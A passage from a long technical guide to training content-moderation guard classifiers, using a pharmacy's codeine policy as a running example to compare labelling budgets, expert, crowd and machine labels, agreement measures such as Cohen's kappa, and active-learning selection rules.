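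Examples also make each decision slower or more expensive, since the model has to process them every time. In the Bluesky test, Gemma 4 took more than six times as long with examples as with the full written policy, and the cost of using Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6 roughly tripled. Much of the increase came from images in the example posts, so it should be smaller for text messages.

### Five examples of a new rule and a hundred borrowed ones

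A team that discovers a new kind of violation may have only the few cases that revealed it and be unable to choose better ones. Balashankar, Ma and colleagues (2023) studied this situation in *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, using PaLM 62B, a Google language model. They trained the model on four rules, then gave it five random examples of a fifth rule.

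In the first of two datasets, the model reads a situation and an action and rates the action from very bad to very good. In one situation, a man's wife may leave him because of his snoring, and the action is "preventing someone from being able to sleep", which is bad. The five rules are areas of morality, such as harm, fairness and betrayal. The second dataset contains Wikipedia comments, and its rules cover threats, insults and the like.

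Five examples alone barely improved the moral judgements. The researchers then searched the old rules' training data for the 100 examples most similar to the five new ones, and prompt-tuned the model on all 105. The simplest version of the search compared examples by the words they shared, after removing words like "the" and "of".

The table averages the published results over the five rules in each dataset. AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random violation higher than a random acceptable comment, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

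| Examples used for the new rule | Moral judgements (F1, %) | Toxic comments (AUC) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 22.9 | 0.73 |
| Five | 23.4 | 0.77 |
| Five, plus 100 random old ones | 24.2 | not reported |
| Five, plus 100 similar old ones | 37.4 | 0.89 |

Balashankar and colleagues put the improvement over their other methods at 7 to 17 points of F1 on moral judgements and 9 to 13 points of AUC on toxic comments. Random old examples hardly helped, so similarity mattered more than the number of examples added. Borrowing more than 100 brought diminishing returns. The training method also mattered. When the researchers adjusted all of the model's parameters on the same 105 examples, the average score for moral judgements was 31.5.

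Borrowed examples didn't fully replace labels. A classifier trained on plenty of data for all five rules scored 53.2 on the moral judgements, and the borrowed examples closed a little under half of the gap between 22.9 and that score.

Examples from the old rules did protect against an unlucky choice of new ones. For the harm rule, prompt-tuning on five random examples gave a score of 31.6. When the five were those most like the old rules' examples, the score fell to 9.0, far below the 31.0 that the model achieved with no examples of the new rule, so a team that tunes a model on only five cases may well make it worse. Adding 100 similar old examples brought the score back up to 32.7.

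The pharmacy would most naturally borrow examples from its labelled traffic at home. This should work for a new topic, but it is dangerous for a new norm. In both datasets, the new rule did not change the old judgements. But the pharmacy's home messages most similar to "Which of your branches will sell me codeine without a prescription?" are labelled "allowed", so a search for similar examples would retrieve labels that are now wrong.

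One remedy is to attach the policy to each example. To train Ant Group's guard, its developers edited existing rules, for instance by widening one or adding an exemption, and relabelled the same content under the new text. Some labels changed from unsafe to safe or the reverse. The codeine question could appear twice in the training data, as allowed under the home policy and forbidden under the new one. As with Chakrabarti and colleagues' CoPE, the guard has to use the rule to label both correctly, so the old examples stay useful.

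A team can also have a language model generate the missing examples. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) report in *Rapid Response* that generated variants can let a guard learn each style of attack from a single observed case.

Someone still has to check that the generated labels are right. *SingGuard* describes a process in which several models label each item independently and the developers keep it only if the labels match. On a set labelled by people, more than 90% of the safe-or-unsafe labels from this process were correct. That's good enough for bulk training data, but the errors may well cluster where a local rule differs from the labels all the models would give by default, and checking for agreement won't catch those errors.

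### From 80 labels to 2,000

The best-known case for small training sets comes from the same period. As the first section described, Mozes and colleagues tuned PaLM 62B on 80 examples, and it beat BERT, an older model trained on 24,000. They also tested T5 XXL, which has 11 billion parameters, and trained both it and PaLM on up to 2,000 examples.

The first two rows below show F1 and the last two show AUC. The few-shot column gives PaLM's best result with 6 or 12 examples in the prompt.

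| Task | PaLM, few-shot | PaLM, 80 | PaLM, 2,000 | T5, 80 | T5, 2,000 | BERT, full dataset |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tricky offensive messages | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Offence over several turns | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Dismissive comments | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Unhealthy comments | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

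The first row shows that the number of labels needed depends strongly on the model. Eighty labels seemed to be plenty for PaLM, but with the same number T5 was almost useless because it tended to put everything in the more common class. With 2,000 labels, T5 caught up with PaLM.

Eighty labels were also too few to tune the larger model well on some tasks. For dismissive comments, PaLM tuned on 80 examples scored 0.74, below both BERT (0.82) and its own few-shot result (0.81). It also trailed both on the general "unhealthy" label. With 2,000 examples, PaLM beat both on every task in the table. A team with 80 labels should therefore try putting a dozen of them in a prompt before assuming that training is better.

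With 2,000 examples, T5 reached 0.91 on single messages but only 0.48 on longer conversations, so a good curve on one kind of input doesn't guarantee a good one on another. The pharmacy may see the same difference between one-line questions and chats in which a customer reveals the real request only in the fifth message.

The count of 80 excludes the work of finding violations, as well as the 500 validation labels. Each classifier learned from 40 violations and 40 acceptable comments. Only 3% of the comments in the full training data were dismissive, so finding 40 by labelling comments at random would take about 1,300 labels. The researchers could skip this search because their comments were already labelled. At the pharmacy, where 1% of messages are violations, finding 40 at random would take about 4,000 labels.

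Both 2023 studies are now out of date as measurements of what a model can do. PaLM's context window, the amount of text it could process at once, was too small for 80 examples, so Mozes and colleagues couldn't compare prompting and tuning on the same data. The Bluesky test, by contrast, put roughly a hundred posts, including images, into one prompt.

More importantly, the older models were given very little written policy. For the comment tasks, the prompt was only a question, such as whether the text was dismissive. The Wikipedia test in the study of borrowed examples used a similar question, which named the rule without defining it. The models therefore had to learn from the labels what the annotators meant by these terms. A current guard can get much of this from a page of definitions and exceptions, so its curve starts much higher and the first 80 labels add less.

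It is less clear how much the newer models have shortened the rest of the curve. Kazemi Rad and colleagues measured performance on new policies without any labels, and Majumdar and colleagues stopped at ten examples of each kind. Neither study followed one model from a written policy through 80 labels to 2,000. The older curves are still useful for their shape and for showing that it changes with the model and the task, but their numbers aren't a reliable basis for the pharmacy's budget.

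### The labels hidden upstream

AdaGuard has fewer parameters than T5 XXL but works without any labels for the new policy, whereas T5 needed many hundreds. AdaGuard had already learned from other people's data how to apply policies. A reported count usually includes only the labels that a team added to a model which had already learned from many more.

The clearest example concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a guard that reads a record of everything an agent did. The guard also reads short descriptions of the policies in a library, selects those that seem to apply, and retrieves their full text before judging the agent's behaviour. A company can add a policy to the library without labelling any data.

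To teach the guard this routine, Jiang and colleagues generated more than 20,000 agent records, each with an applicable policy, a safety label and an explanation. They shuffled the policies and added decoys so that the model couldn't succeed by memorising a policy's number or position. The 4-billion-parameter model's average F1 over six benchmarks rose from 58.5 before this training to 88.2 after it. A company can use the finished guard without labelling any data, but its makers needed labelled records to train it.

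The same accounting changes how several other small numbers look:

| Method | New examples | Labelled examples already used |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ant Group's guard under a new policy | 0 | about 3.1 million |
| RePolicy's guard | 0 | more than 20,000 |
| Borrowed examples, moral judgements | 5 | 60,000 |
| Borrowed examples, toxic comments | 5 | 100,000 |
| Precedents, test on a new policy | 16 | 1,600 |
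| PaLM with prompt-tuning | 80 | no separate safety dataset |

The 1,600 comes from a stricter test by Yang and colleagues, in which their guard was trained on ten policies with 160 images each and was then given 16 images for an eleventh. It scored an F1 of 0.659 on the new policy, while an otherwise similar model trained to apply fixed policies scored 0.492 because it missed about 64% of the violations. PaLM's 80 is the count in the table that comes closest to including all the safety labels involved, though the model's pretraining also included an enormous amount of ordinary writing about what people find offensive.

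The pharmacy doesn't pay for upstream labels if somebody else already has, but those labels influence which way the guard tends to decide when the new policy is unclear, and they can make the guard worse. Majumdar and colleagues compared Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, with the general model behind it. The extra safety training had made Llama Guard harder to adapt to a new policy. On random Bluesky posts, with Bluesky's policy in the prompt, the general model scored an F1 of 0.44 and Llama Guard scored 0.24. Llama Guard scored 0.14 with its own list.

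According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), users of the original Llama Guard can switch off one of its categories, but larger changes to the category list require retraining. Guards designed to accept any policy don't have this limit, but they can still flag too much. Shieldstral, one such guard, flagged 34% of random Bluesky posts, and the general model it came from flagged 10%, though people judged only 2.7% of the posts unsafe.

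The same problem appears on the agent benchmarks, where Llama Guard 4 averaged 42.2 and the small general model that Jiang and colleagues started from averaged 58.5. The labels Llama Guard 4 was trained on came from a different task and policy, and had not carried over. Before training on its first labels, the pharmacy should use some of them to compare a specialised guard with the general model it was built from, giving both the same written policy.

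## Choosing between a few expert labels and many cheap ones

The pharmacy's team has a guard and a draft policy, and now has to decide who will label the messages. A local pharmacist's labels are accurate but expensive. Crowd workers charge a few cents a label, and a language model can label the whole pool for a few dollars. Two recent experiments seem to support opposite choices. At Google, a few hundred expert labels did better than 100,000 crowd labels. In a study of German TikTok comments, about 25,000 machine-made labels did better than 3,800 human ones. To make sense of either result, the team needs a way to measure label quality without a set of known correct answers.

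### What Cohen's kappa measures

When violations are rare, two judges can agree on almost everything without reading a single message. Suppose each flags 5% of messages at random. They both flag a message 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05) and both pass it 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), so they agree on 90.5% of messages. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each judge flags, then

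κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

For the random judges *p*ₒ and *p*ₑ are both 0.905, so kappa is 0.

Now take two careful judges who read everything and each make a mistake on 5% of messages, independently of each other. They agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which again comes to 90.5%. Their kappa depends on how many of the messages are violations:

| Share of violations | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
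|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 90.5% | 50.0% | 0.81 |
| 40% | 90.5% | 51.6% | 0.80 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 82.8% | 0.45 |
| 1% | 90.5% | 88.9% | 0.14 |

The judges are equally accurate in every row, but a larger share of their flags are wrong when violations are rarer. When 1% of messages are violations, about five in six of the messages each judge flags are acceptable, and a guard trained on those labels would learn to block acceptable messages.

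Published data follow the same pattern. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports on four text-coding studies in which fewer than 14% of labels were positive. Coders agreed on more than 85% of cases, yet Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that works with any number of coders, was below 0.45.

Krause and Chang, who ran the Google experiment, write that a kappa above 0.8 is widely considered exceptionally good and that one above 0.4 is generally acceptable. These cut-offs don't account for the share of violations. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) simulated error-prone annotators and found that when labels were very rare or very common, one chance-corrected measure fell, another rose and a third stayed the same. It advises against applying labels such as "good" or "poor" universally. A team that reports agreement should therefore state the share of violations,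 the measure used and a confidence interval, the last of which James (2026) recommends in *Counting on Consensus*.

### How expert agreement limits what a team can show

If two pharmacists agree with each other at a kappa of 0.8, and the guard agrees with each of them at 0.8, the team can't use their labels to tell the guard from a third pharmacist. If the guard's agreement is above 0.8, the score is hard to interpret. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) warns that a classifier that beats a reasonable model of a human may only have learned the noise in the dataset.

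Agreement between annotators is not a ceiling on machine performance, though many researchers say it is. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed this by simulation in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Two simulated annotators applied the same rule with a lot of random variation. Each labelled half of 1,000 training examples, and both labelled a test set. The annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, but a model trained on their labels agreed with them at about 0.35 because it averaged out their random mistakes. The model's agreement with the annotators was often higher than their agreement with each other even when they had different thresholds, as long as its inputs included most of the information they were using.

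If 40% of messages are violations, a flawless guard would agree with either of the careful judges in the table above at a kappa of 0.90, although the judges agree with each other at only 0.80. These figures assume that the judges make mistakes independently. If both pharmacists learned the same outdated rule about codeine, they would agree closely, and a guard that copied their error would outscore one that applied the current law. To show that a guard is better than its experts, the team needs better labels than one expert's first opinion, such as labels decided by several experts in discussion.

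### Google's few hundred expert labels

Krause and Chang wanted to fine-tune models to recognise unsafe advertisements. In their method, a language model given only a prompt, such as a definition of clickbait and perhaps a few examples, first labels a large set of ads as clickbait or benign. A program then groups similar ads within each label. Where a clickbait group overlaps a benign one, the model probably can't distinguish the two reliably, so the program selects the most similar ads with different labels. These are likely to be near the boundary, where a label is most informative.

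Experts judge the selected pairs. If there are too many, those that cover more of the data take priority. The team retrains the model on some of the experts' labels, tests it on the rest and repeats the process. It stops when the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or when the model stops improving. In the experiments, every model stopped improving before it reached that level of agreement, after six rounds on an easier task and five on a harder one.

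The comparison models learned from about 100,000 crowd labels per task. Krause and Chang used two sizes of Google's Gemini Nano, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters. The table shows each model's agreement (kappa) with the experts, next to two human benchmarks.

| Model and task | Trained on crowd labels | Trained on expert labels | Crowd workers with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
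| 1.8B, easier | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 1.8B, harder | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| 3.25B, easier | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 3.25B, harder | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

The larger model improved by 55% to 65% with a tiny fraction of the labels. The smaller model hardly changed, which suggests that the model itself limited its performance. Still, it did as well with a few hundred labels as with 100,000.

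The 10,000-fold reduction in training data in the post's title refers to production systems, for which Krause and Chang published no data. The reductions they report, from 100,000 labels to 450 and 250, are 222-fold and 400-fold. If two experts judged every ad, including those kept for evaluation, they made roughly 1,300 judgements for the easier task and 800 for the harder one. On that count, using experts is cheaper unless an expert's judgement costs more than about 77 times as much as a crowd worker's for the easier task, or 125 times as much for the harder one.

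The reason the expert labels did better is less clear. About 5% of the crowd-labelled ads were violations, compared with 40% of the expert-labelled ones. The two sets also differed in who judged the ads and how the ads were chosen. Krause and Chang didn't test expert labels on unselected ads or crowd labels on the selected ones. They also didn't rebalance the crowd data, which would have taken almost no work. The 100,000 crowd labels included 5,000 violations, enough to build a set of 12,500 that was 40% violations.

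Poor crowd labels seem to have been only part of the problem. Crowd workers agreed with experts at 0.59 and 0.41, slightly better than the best model trained on expert labels. The larger model trained on the crowd's labels reached only 0.36 and 0.23, so it failed to learn much of the information in those labels.

The test also favoured the expert-trained models. The evaluation ads came from the same selection loop as those models' training ads, so they too were confusing cases and included many violations. In Google's real traffic, fewer than 1% of ads are clickbait, so a model trained on data with 40% violations might flag too many ads. The evaluation sets were also small. With 150 ads, a kappa of 0.38 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.15, as large as the whole gain on the harder task.

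Krause and Chang say that experts reliably outperform crowd labels only if they agree with each other at a kappa above 0.8. Their own experts reached 0.78 on the harder task, and the larger model still improved.

### Twenty-five thousand machine-made labels

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared human and machine labels for finding hostility towards immigrants in comments on German political parties' TikTok accounts. From about 278,000 comments, a language model, Llama 3.3, picked out the 25,974 that discussed immigration. Six crowd workers labelled 5,000 of these. Three to six workers judged each of the 1,200 evaluation comments, and one worker judged each of the 3,800 training comments. GPT-5.2 labelled the whole pool.

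The researchers trained four small classifiers, with 110 to 278 million parameters, under seven conditions. The table gives average macro F1 over ten runs. "Chosen" means that active learning picked the comments with the least certain predictions.

| Training labels | Number | Cost | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human, random | 530 | $44 | 0.695 | 0.677 | 0.690 | 0.702 |
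| Human, chosen | 530 | $44 | 0.714 | 0.703 | 0.706 | 0.704 |
| GPT-5.2, random | 530 | $0.57 | 0.713 | 0.699 | 0.701 | 0.703 |
| GPT-5.2, chosen | 530 | $0.57 | 0.713 | 0.714 | 0.720 | 0.677 |
| Human, all | 3,800 | $316 | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| GPT-5.2, same comments | 3,800 | $4.10 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5.2, whole pool | 24,774 | $28 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |

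On the same 3,800 comments, machine labels were about as good for training as human ones, and clearly better for ModernGBERT. Training on machine labels for the whole pool beat training on human labels for three of the four classifiers, at about a tenth of the cost. The fourth, german-bert, got worse with more machine labels. On the hostile comments alone, ModernGBERT's F1 rose from 0.573 with human labels to 0.656 with the machine-labelled pool, while german-bert's fell from 0.603 to 0.560. Qwen3.5's labels roughly matched human labels once it had labelled the whole pool.

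Active learning gave no reliable gain over choosing comments at random. It started from 30 labelled comments and added 50 in each of ten rounds. With human labels, choosing the most uncertain comments raised the final score by between 0.002 and 0.026 compared with random selection. With GPT-5.2's labels, it helped two classifiers, made no difference to german-bert and lowered xlm-r-base's score by 0.026. Three other selection methods did no better across the learning curve.

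The human training labels in this study were also cheap, since each was a single crowd worker's opinion. On the evaluation comments, two workers agreed at an average kappa of only 0.47. An outside expert who relabelled 120 of those comments agreed with individual workers at 0.65 and with their majority vote at 0.73. Majority votes are therefore a reasonable basis for evaluation, but the study doesn't show that machine labels can beat an expert's.

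Machine labels also have faults that don't show up in F1 scores. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels gave over 90% confidence to 11% to 30% of their errors, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A team that sends only low-confidence cases to human reviewers would therefore miss more mistakes. Both language models also over-flagged comments about border control, at a rate about 50 percentage points higher than the crowd workers did. These comments made up only 1% of the evaluation set, so the error barely affected the overall score.

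*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) found a similar problem in detecting sexism in Arabic YouTube comments. GPT-5.6 Terra scored close to small classifiers trained on human labels, but it made different mistakes. It flagged religious advice about modest dress and neutral debate about gender roles, even though its prompt included the annotators' definition of sexism. The classifiers missed sexism that was implicit or sounded benevolent.

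### Where each result should hold

Ordinary crowd labels mostly did worse than the alternative in both experiments. The experiments differ most in how rare the violations were. GPT-5.2 classed about 22% of the filtered TikTok comments as hostile, so 530 random picks would contain about 115 hostile ones. At the pharmacy, where 1% of messages are violations, 530 random picks would contain about five. Violations were rarer still among Google's ads, and its selection loop had to find them as well as choose the informative ones. Active learning could help less in the TikTok study because Llama had already done most of the searching for hostile comments.

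That filter may have missed some hostile comments. Hakimi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check 500 of the comments that Llama had rejected, and it found no references to immigration. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, or about 1,500 of the roughly 252,000 rejected comments, compared with the 5,651 that GPT-5.2 found hostile inside the pool. GPT-5.2 is also a language model, so it could have overlooked the same coded language as the filter.

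The size of the model being trained also matters. The TikTok classifiers were small and had to learn the rule mostly from labels, so most benefited from having 25,000 of them. Google's models were at least six times larger and had already learned a good deal about language and advertising. A few hundred labels near the boundary may have been enough to correct their errors.

Cheap labels work best when their mistakes are random. If three workers are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right 90% of the time. With five workers, this rises to 94%. Extra votes don't correct a shared mistake, such as several language models all assuming that codeine is sold over the counter.

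The pharmacy therefore needs some expert labels even if a machine supplies most of the training data. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about estimating a quantity, such as how politeness relates to cautious wording, on a fixed budget. Researchers can buy exact labels, or cheaper judgements about which of two machine-made labels is closer to the truth. Without a meaningful share of exact labels, the estimate can stay wrong however much data they collect. The cheaper judgements are worth adding when their information justifies their price. The proof doesn't cover training a classifier, but the reason for keeping some exact labels is the same, since only they can reveal an error that all the cheap labels share.

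### Two simple questions in place of one

A team can try improving its questions before paying for better judges. Hakimi and colleagues first ran a pilot in which ten crowd workers answered one question, whether a comment was anti-immigrant. Agreement was very low, with a Fleiss' kappa (the version of kappa for more than two judges) of 0.175. The workers disagreed about where criticising a policy becomes attacking a group of people.

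The researchers then split the question in two, asking whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. A comment counts as hostile only if both answers are yes. With these questions, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 in a new pilot and 0.43 in the main round. The split also showed where workers still disagreed, which was more often about the portrayal than about the reference.

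The new questions probably weren't the only reason agreement rose. The second group of workers was new and had to pass a qualification test. The researchers also dropped two of the eight workers, one of them for agreeing too little with the others. Removing such a worker raises agreement whatever the question.

Splitting the question in two also helped GPT-5.2. It labelled 30.2% of the pool hostile when asked one question and 21.8% when asked two, almost the same as the crowd's 21.7% on the evaluation comments. Its agreement with the crowd's majority on those comments rose from 77.3% to 84.4%. With one question, it had flagged almost any comment that combined immigration with a negative tone. It flagged 62% of comments on welfare and economic competition with one question and 34% with two, while people flagged 33%.

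With 3,800 labels, using two questions instead of one brought machine labels from worse than human labels to about as good. Classifiers trained on the one-question labels scored between 0.703 and 0.710, below the human-trained version of every classifier. The two-question labels raised each score by 0.018 to 0.050.

Hakimi and colleagues conclude that machine labels have an advantage only with the two-question format, but their own results for the whole pool contradict this. Even the one-question labels produced scores of 0.739 to 0.751 on that pool, beating human labels on three classifiers and falling 0.001 short on the fourth. The two prompts also used different definitions. Opposition to immigration policies was defined as hostile in the one-question prompt, whereas the second of the two questions was about how a comment portrayed people, so some of the improvement may have come from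 a clearer policy.

For the pharmacy, "Is this customer seeking improper access to medicine?" could be split into "Is the customer asking how to get a medicine that needs a prescription here?" and "Do they want it without a valid prescription?" The answer to the first question is yes for both messages in the codeine boundary pair, but the answer to the second is yes only for the forbidden one. If a judge mislabels either message, the team can see which question the judge got wrong.

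### Error, vagueness and values

Judges may disagree because someone made a mistake, because they read an unclear policy differently, or because they hold different values. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, point out that each cause needs a different remedy, and that a majority vote hides which one led to the disagreement. Mistakes call for training and quality control, and an unclear policy needs to be made clearer. When people's values differ, someone has to decide whose view the boundary should follow.

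To find the cause, they fitted a short list of rules, such as "unsafe if the text contains both of these features", to each rater's past labels. This let them compare raters without asking anyone to explain their ratings. They used 350 chatbot conversations, all rated by the same 123 people.

Some raters had mistakenly called a conversation unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, although their task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. Here the policy was vague, because the instructions didn't say whether changing the subject was enough. Differences between groups of raters were harder to classify. In one conversation the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Raters with a college education tended to call this unsafe, perhaps because it resembled medical advice, while raters with less formal education tended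 to accept it. The groups may have valued caution differently or disagreed about what counts as medical advice. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that vagueness and differences in values often overlap.

The pharmacy's team can often separate the causes of disagreement by going back to its judges. A judge who misread the message will usually correct the label on a second look. If the judges read it correctly but still disagree, the team can add a sentence to the policy that settles the case. If a judge then applies the new sentence but thinks it is wrong, the disagreement is about values, and more labels won't resolve it.

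Experts also disagree with one another. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented mental-health messages. Their agreement was poor, even though they had a detailed scale for each of eight factors and a 90-minute session to practise together. About 27% of the variation in their ratings came from real differences between the replies, and the rest came from disagreement and measurement error. They disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm than about those on attention-deficit disorder.

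The psychiatrists agreed least on whether a reply made the chatbot's limits clear. One gave 92% of replies a score of 2 out of 5 because they didn't explicitly remind the user that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2 in 96% of cases.

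Jafari and colleagues regard this as a conflict of values that better measurement could not remove. The psychiatrists may never agree on what a chatbot should say, but they could probably agree on whether a reply contains a required reminder. Whoever writes the policy could therefore make the labels consistent by choosing one of the two standards. People could still dispute that choice, but they could see it in the policy, whereas an average of 2 and 4 reflects neither psychiatrist's standard.

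The two questions in the TikTok study helped judges agree, but the eight factors did not, probably because most of the factors required an overall judgement of quality or risk. The psychiatrists' scores for the severity and likelihood of harm were almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.91. Splitting a question works better when judges can check at least one of the parts against the text.

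### Keeping every vote

A team can also keep the disagreement between judges in its training data. If two of three pharmacists call a message a violation, a majority vote gives it the same label as if all three had agreed, while a soft label records that two-thirds of them called it a violation. Alternatively, the team can have the model predict each judge's vote separately.

Soft labels do teach a model more about how people vote. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) measured the gap between predicted and actual vote shares on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The gap was 0.36 after training on soft labels and 0.57 after training on majority votes. In the Arabic study, where three native speakers of each dialect judged every comment, soft labels left macro F1 about the same. With soft labels, the classifiers matched the annotators more closely on contested comments but less closely on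 unanimous ones.

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained the same model in all three ways on social media posts that crowd workers had marked as hateful, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed about nearly half of the posts.

| Training method | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Average confidence when wrong on hateful-or-offensive disputes |
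|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority vote | 0.801 | 0.579 | 0.710 |
| Soft labels | 0.802 | 0.577 | 0.648 |
| Each judge separately | 0.826 | 0.545 | 0.495 |

No method was more accurate on the disputed posts, but the model that learned each worker's votes was much less confident when it was wrong. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret, because the "right" answer to a disputed post was usually decided by a vote of two to one, and a different worker might have reversed it. The researchers also averaged the model's separate predictions, which can hide a minority view the model had learned.

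Most of these disputes arose because workers saw the same evidence but drew the line in different places, not because they were careless. The workers had highlighted the words that led to their decision. When two of them disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, their highlights overlapped substantially in 73% of cases.

Muhumuza and colleagues suggest sending posts to a person when the model expects disagreement. But Bazaid and Zubiaga found that neither soft labels nor separate predictions let a model reliably identify contested comments, so the pharmacy can't count on its guard to recognise every message its pharmacists would disagree about. The pharmacy should store the individual votes so that the team knows which old labels to review first when the policy changes.

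## Choosing which examples to label

Suppose the pharmacy's team can label 200 messages from a pool of 10,000. A poor choice could leave it with almost no violations to learn from, or with 50 versions of one question. Six selection rules are common, and they differ on which message to label first.

### Six rules and one pool

The table shows five invented messages. The guard's score is its estimated probability that a message breaks the policy. Each of the other columns is for one selection rule, under which the message with the highest number is labelled first.

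| Message | Guard's score | Typicality | Uncertainty | Positive-first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "What time does the Station Road branch close on Sunday?" | 0.01 | 5.0 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| "My codeine prescription ran out. How do I get a new one today?" | 0.48 | 2.0 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| "My codeine prescription ran out. How do I get more without a new one?" | 0.56 | 2.0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| "Which of your branches will sell me codeine without a prescription?" | 0.94 | 1.7 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
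| A receipt from a shoe shop, pasted in with no question | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Random selection uses none of these numbers. It gives the team a representative sample of its traffic, but if 1% of messages are violations, 200 random messages will contain two on average and have a 13% chance of containing none.

Uncertainty sampling picks the messages whose labels the guard predicts least confidently. Some versions measure confidence by the probability of the most likely label, and others by the gap between the top two labels or by entropy, which is highest when all labels are equally likely. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) notes that all three put the messages in the same order when there are only two labels. The table calculates uncertainty as 1 − |0.5 − score|. This ranks the message from the customer who wants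 a new prescription first, and the message about the shoe receipt above the clearest violation in the pool.

To measure typicality, a program first turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places messages with similar meanings close together. A message's typicality is 1 divided by its average distance from its nearest neighbours, often the nearest 20, and doesn't depend on the guard's score. The pool is full of questions about opening hours, so a message asking about them is 0.2 from its neighbours on average and has a typicality of 5.

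The best-known rule for diversity is core-set selection, which picks messages so that every message in the pool is close to a labelled example. It therefore also selects isolated messages that are irrelevant to the safety boundary, such as a shoe receipt.

A team can also label likely violations first. If it follows the order of the guard's scores, it starts with the plain request for codeine, but the next ten picks may be rewordings of that request. *Positive-First Most Ambiguous* (Zaher, Buisson and Joly, 2026) adds a preference for uncertain cases. Its rule takes messages that score 0.5 or more, starting with those nearest 0.5, and then takes the rest in order of score. In the table, the rule first picks the message from the customer who wants more codeine without a new prescription.

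To choose a boundary pair, someone looks for two similar messages that probably have opposite labels, or writes the second by slightly changing the first. The two messages about a prescription that ran out form such a pair, and the team would label both. This method doesn't involve ranking single messages.

### Typical examples first, uncertain ones later

The best rule depends on how many labels the team can afford. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, found that typical examples help most when labels are few and uncertain ones when labels are many. For small budgets they designed a method called TypiClust:

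1. Train a network on the pool without using any labels, and use it to turn each example into an embedding.
2. Divide the pool into as many clusters as there will be labels at the end of the round, counting both the existing labels and the new batch.
3. Set aside the clusters that already contain a labelled example. From each of the largest remaining clusters, label the most typical example.

One test of TypiClust used CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs that each show one of ten kinds of thing, such as a ship or a cat. With ten labels picked by TypiClust, a classifier reached 93.2% accuracy, a reported 39.4% improvement over random selection. Ten labels were enough for this partly because the classifier also learned from the unlabelled photographs. TypiClust also beat random selection by a large margin with 300 labels for 100 kinds of picture and with 1,000 labels for 200 kinds. "Few"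 therefore meant between one and five labels per kind, and with that many labels the uncertainty-based rules did no better than random selection.

Clustering and typicality were both necessary. Picking a random example from each cluster did worse than TypiClust. Picking typical examples without clustering also did worse, because the most typical examples tend to be near-copies of one another.

The gains are smaller when a network learns from the labelled photographs alone. In *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited*, Hacohen and Weinshall (2023) trained such networks on CIFAR-10 with three budgets. Each network started with some labels, and the rule chose the last 100, 1,000 or 5,000. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

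| Rule | 200 labels | 8,000 labels | 30,000 labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 31.8 | 76.0 | 87.2 |
| Typical (TypiClust) | 34.1 | 75.7 | 87.1 |
| Uncertain (least confident) | 29.7 | 76.1 | 88.1 |
| Diverse (core-set) | 29.4 | 75.8 | 87.7 |

With 200 labels, typical examples beat uncertain ones by more than four points. With 8,000 labels, the choice made almost no difference, and with 30,000 labels, uncertain examples were one point ahead.

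Hard examples seem to be a poor place to start labelling, even when a team can identify them correctly. Hacohen and colleagues tested whether uncertainty sampling does badly early on because a classifier trained on a few examples can't estimate its own uncertainty. They took more reliable uncertainty scores from a network trained on every label in CIFAR-10, and choosing the most uncertain examples by those scores did even worse.

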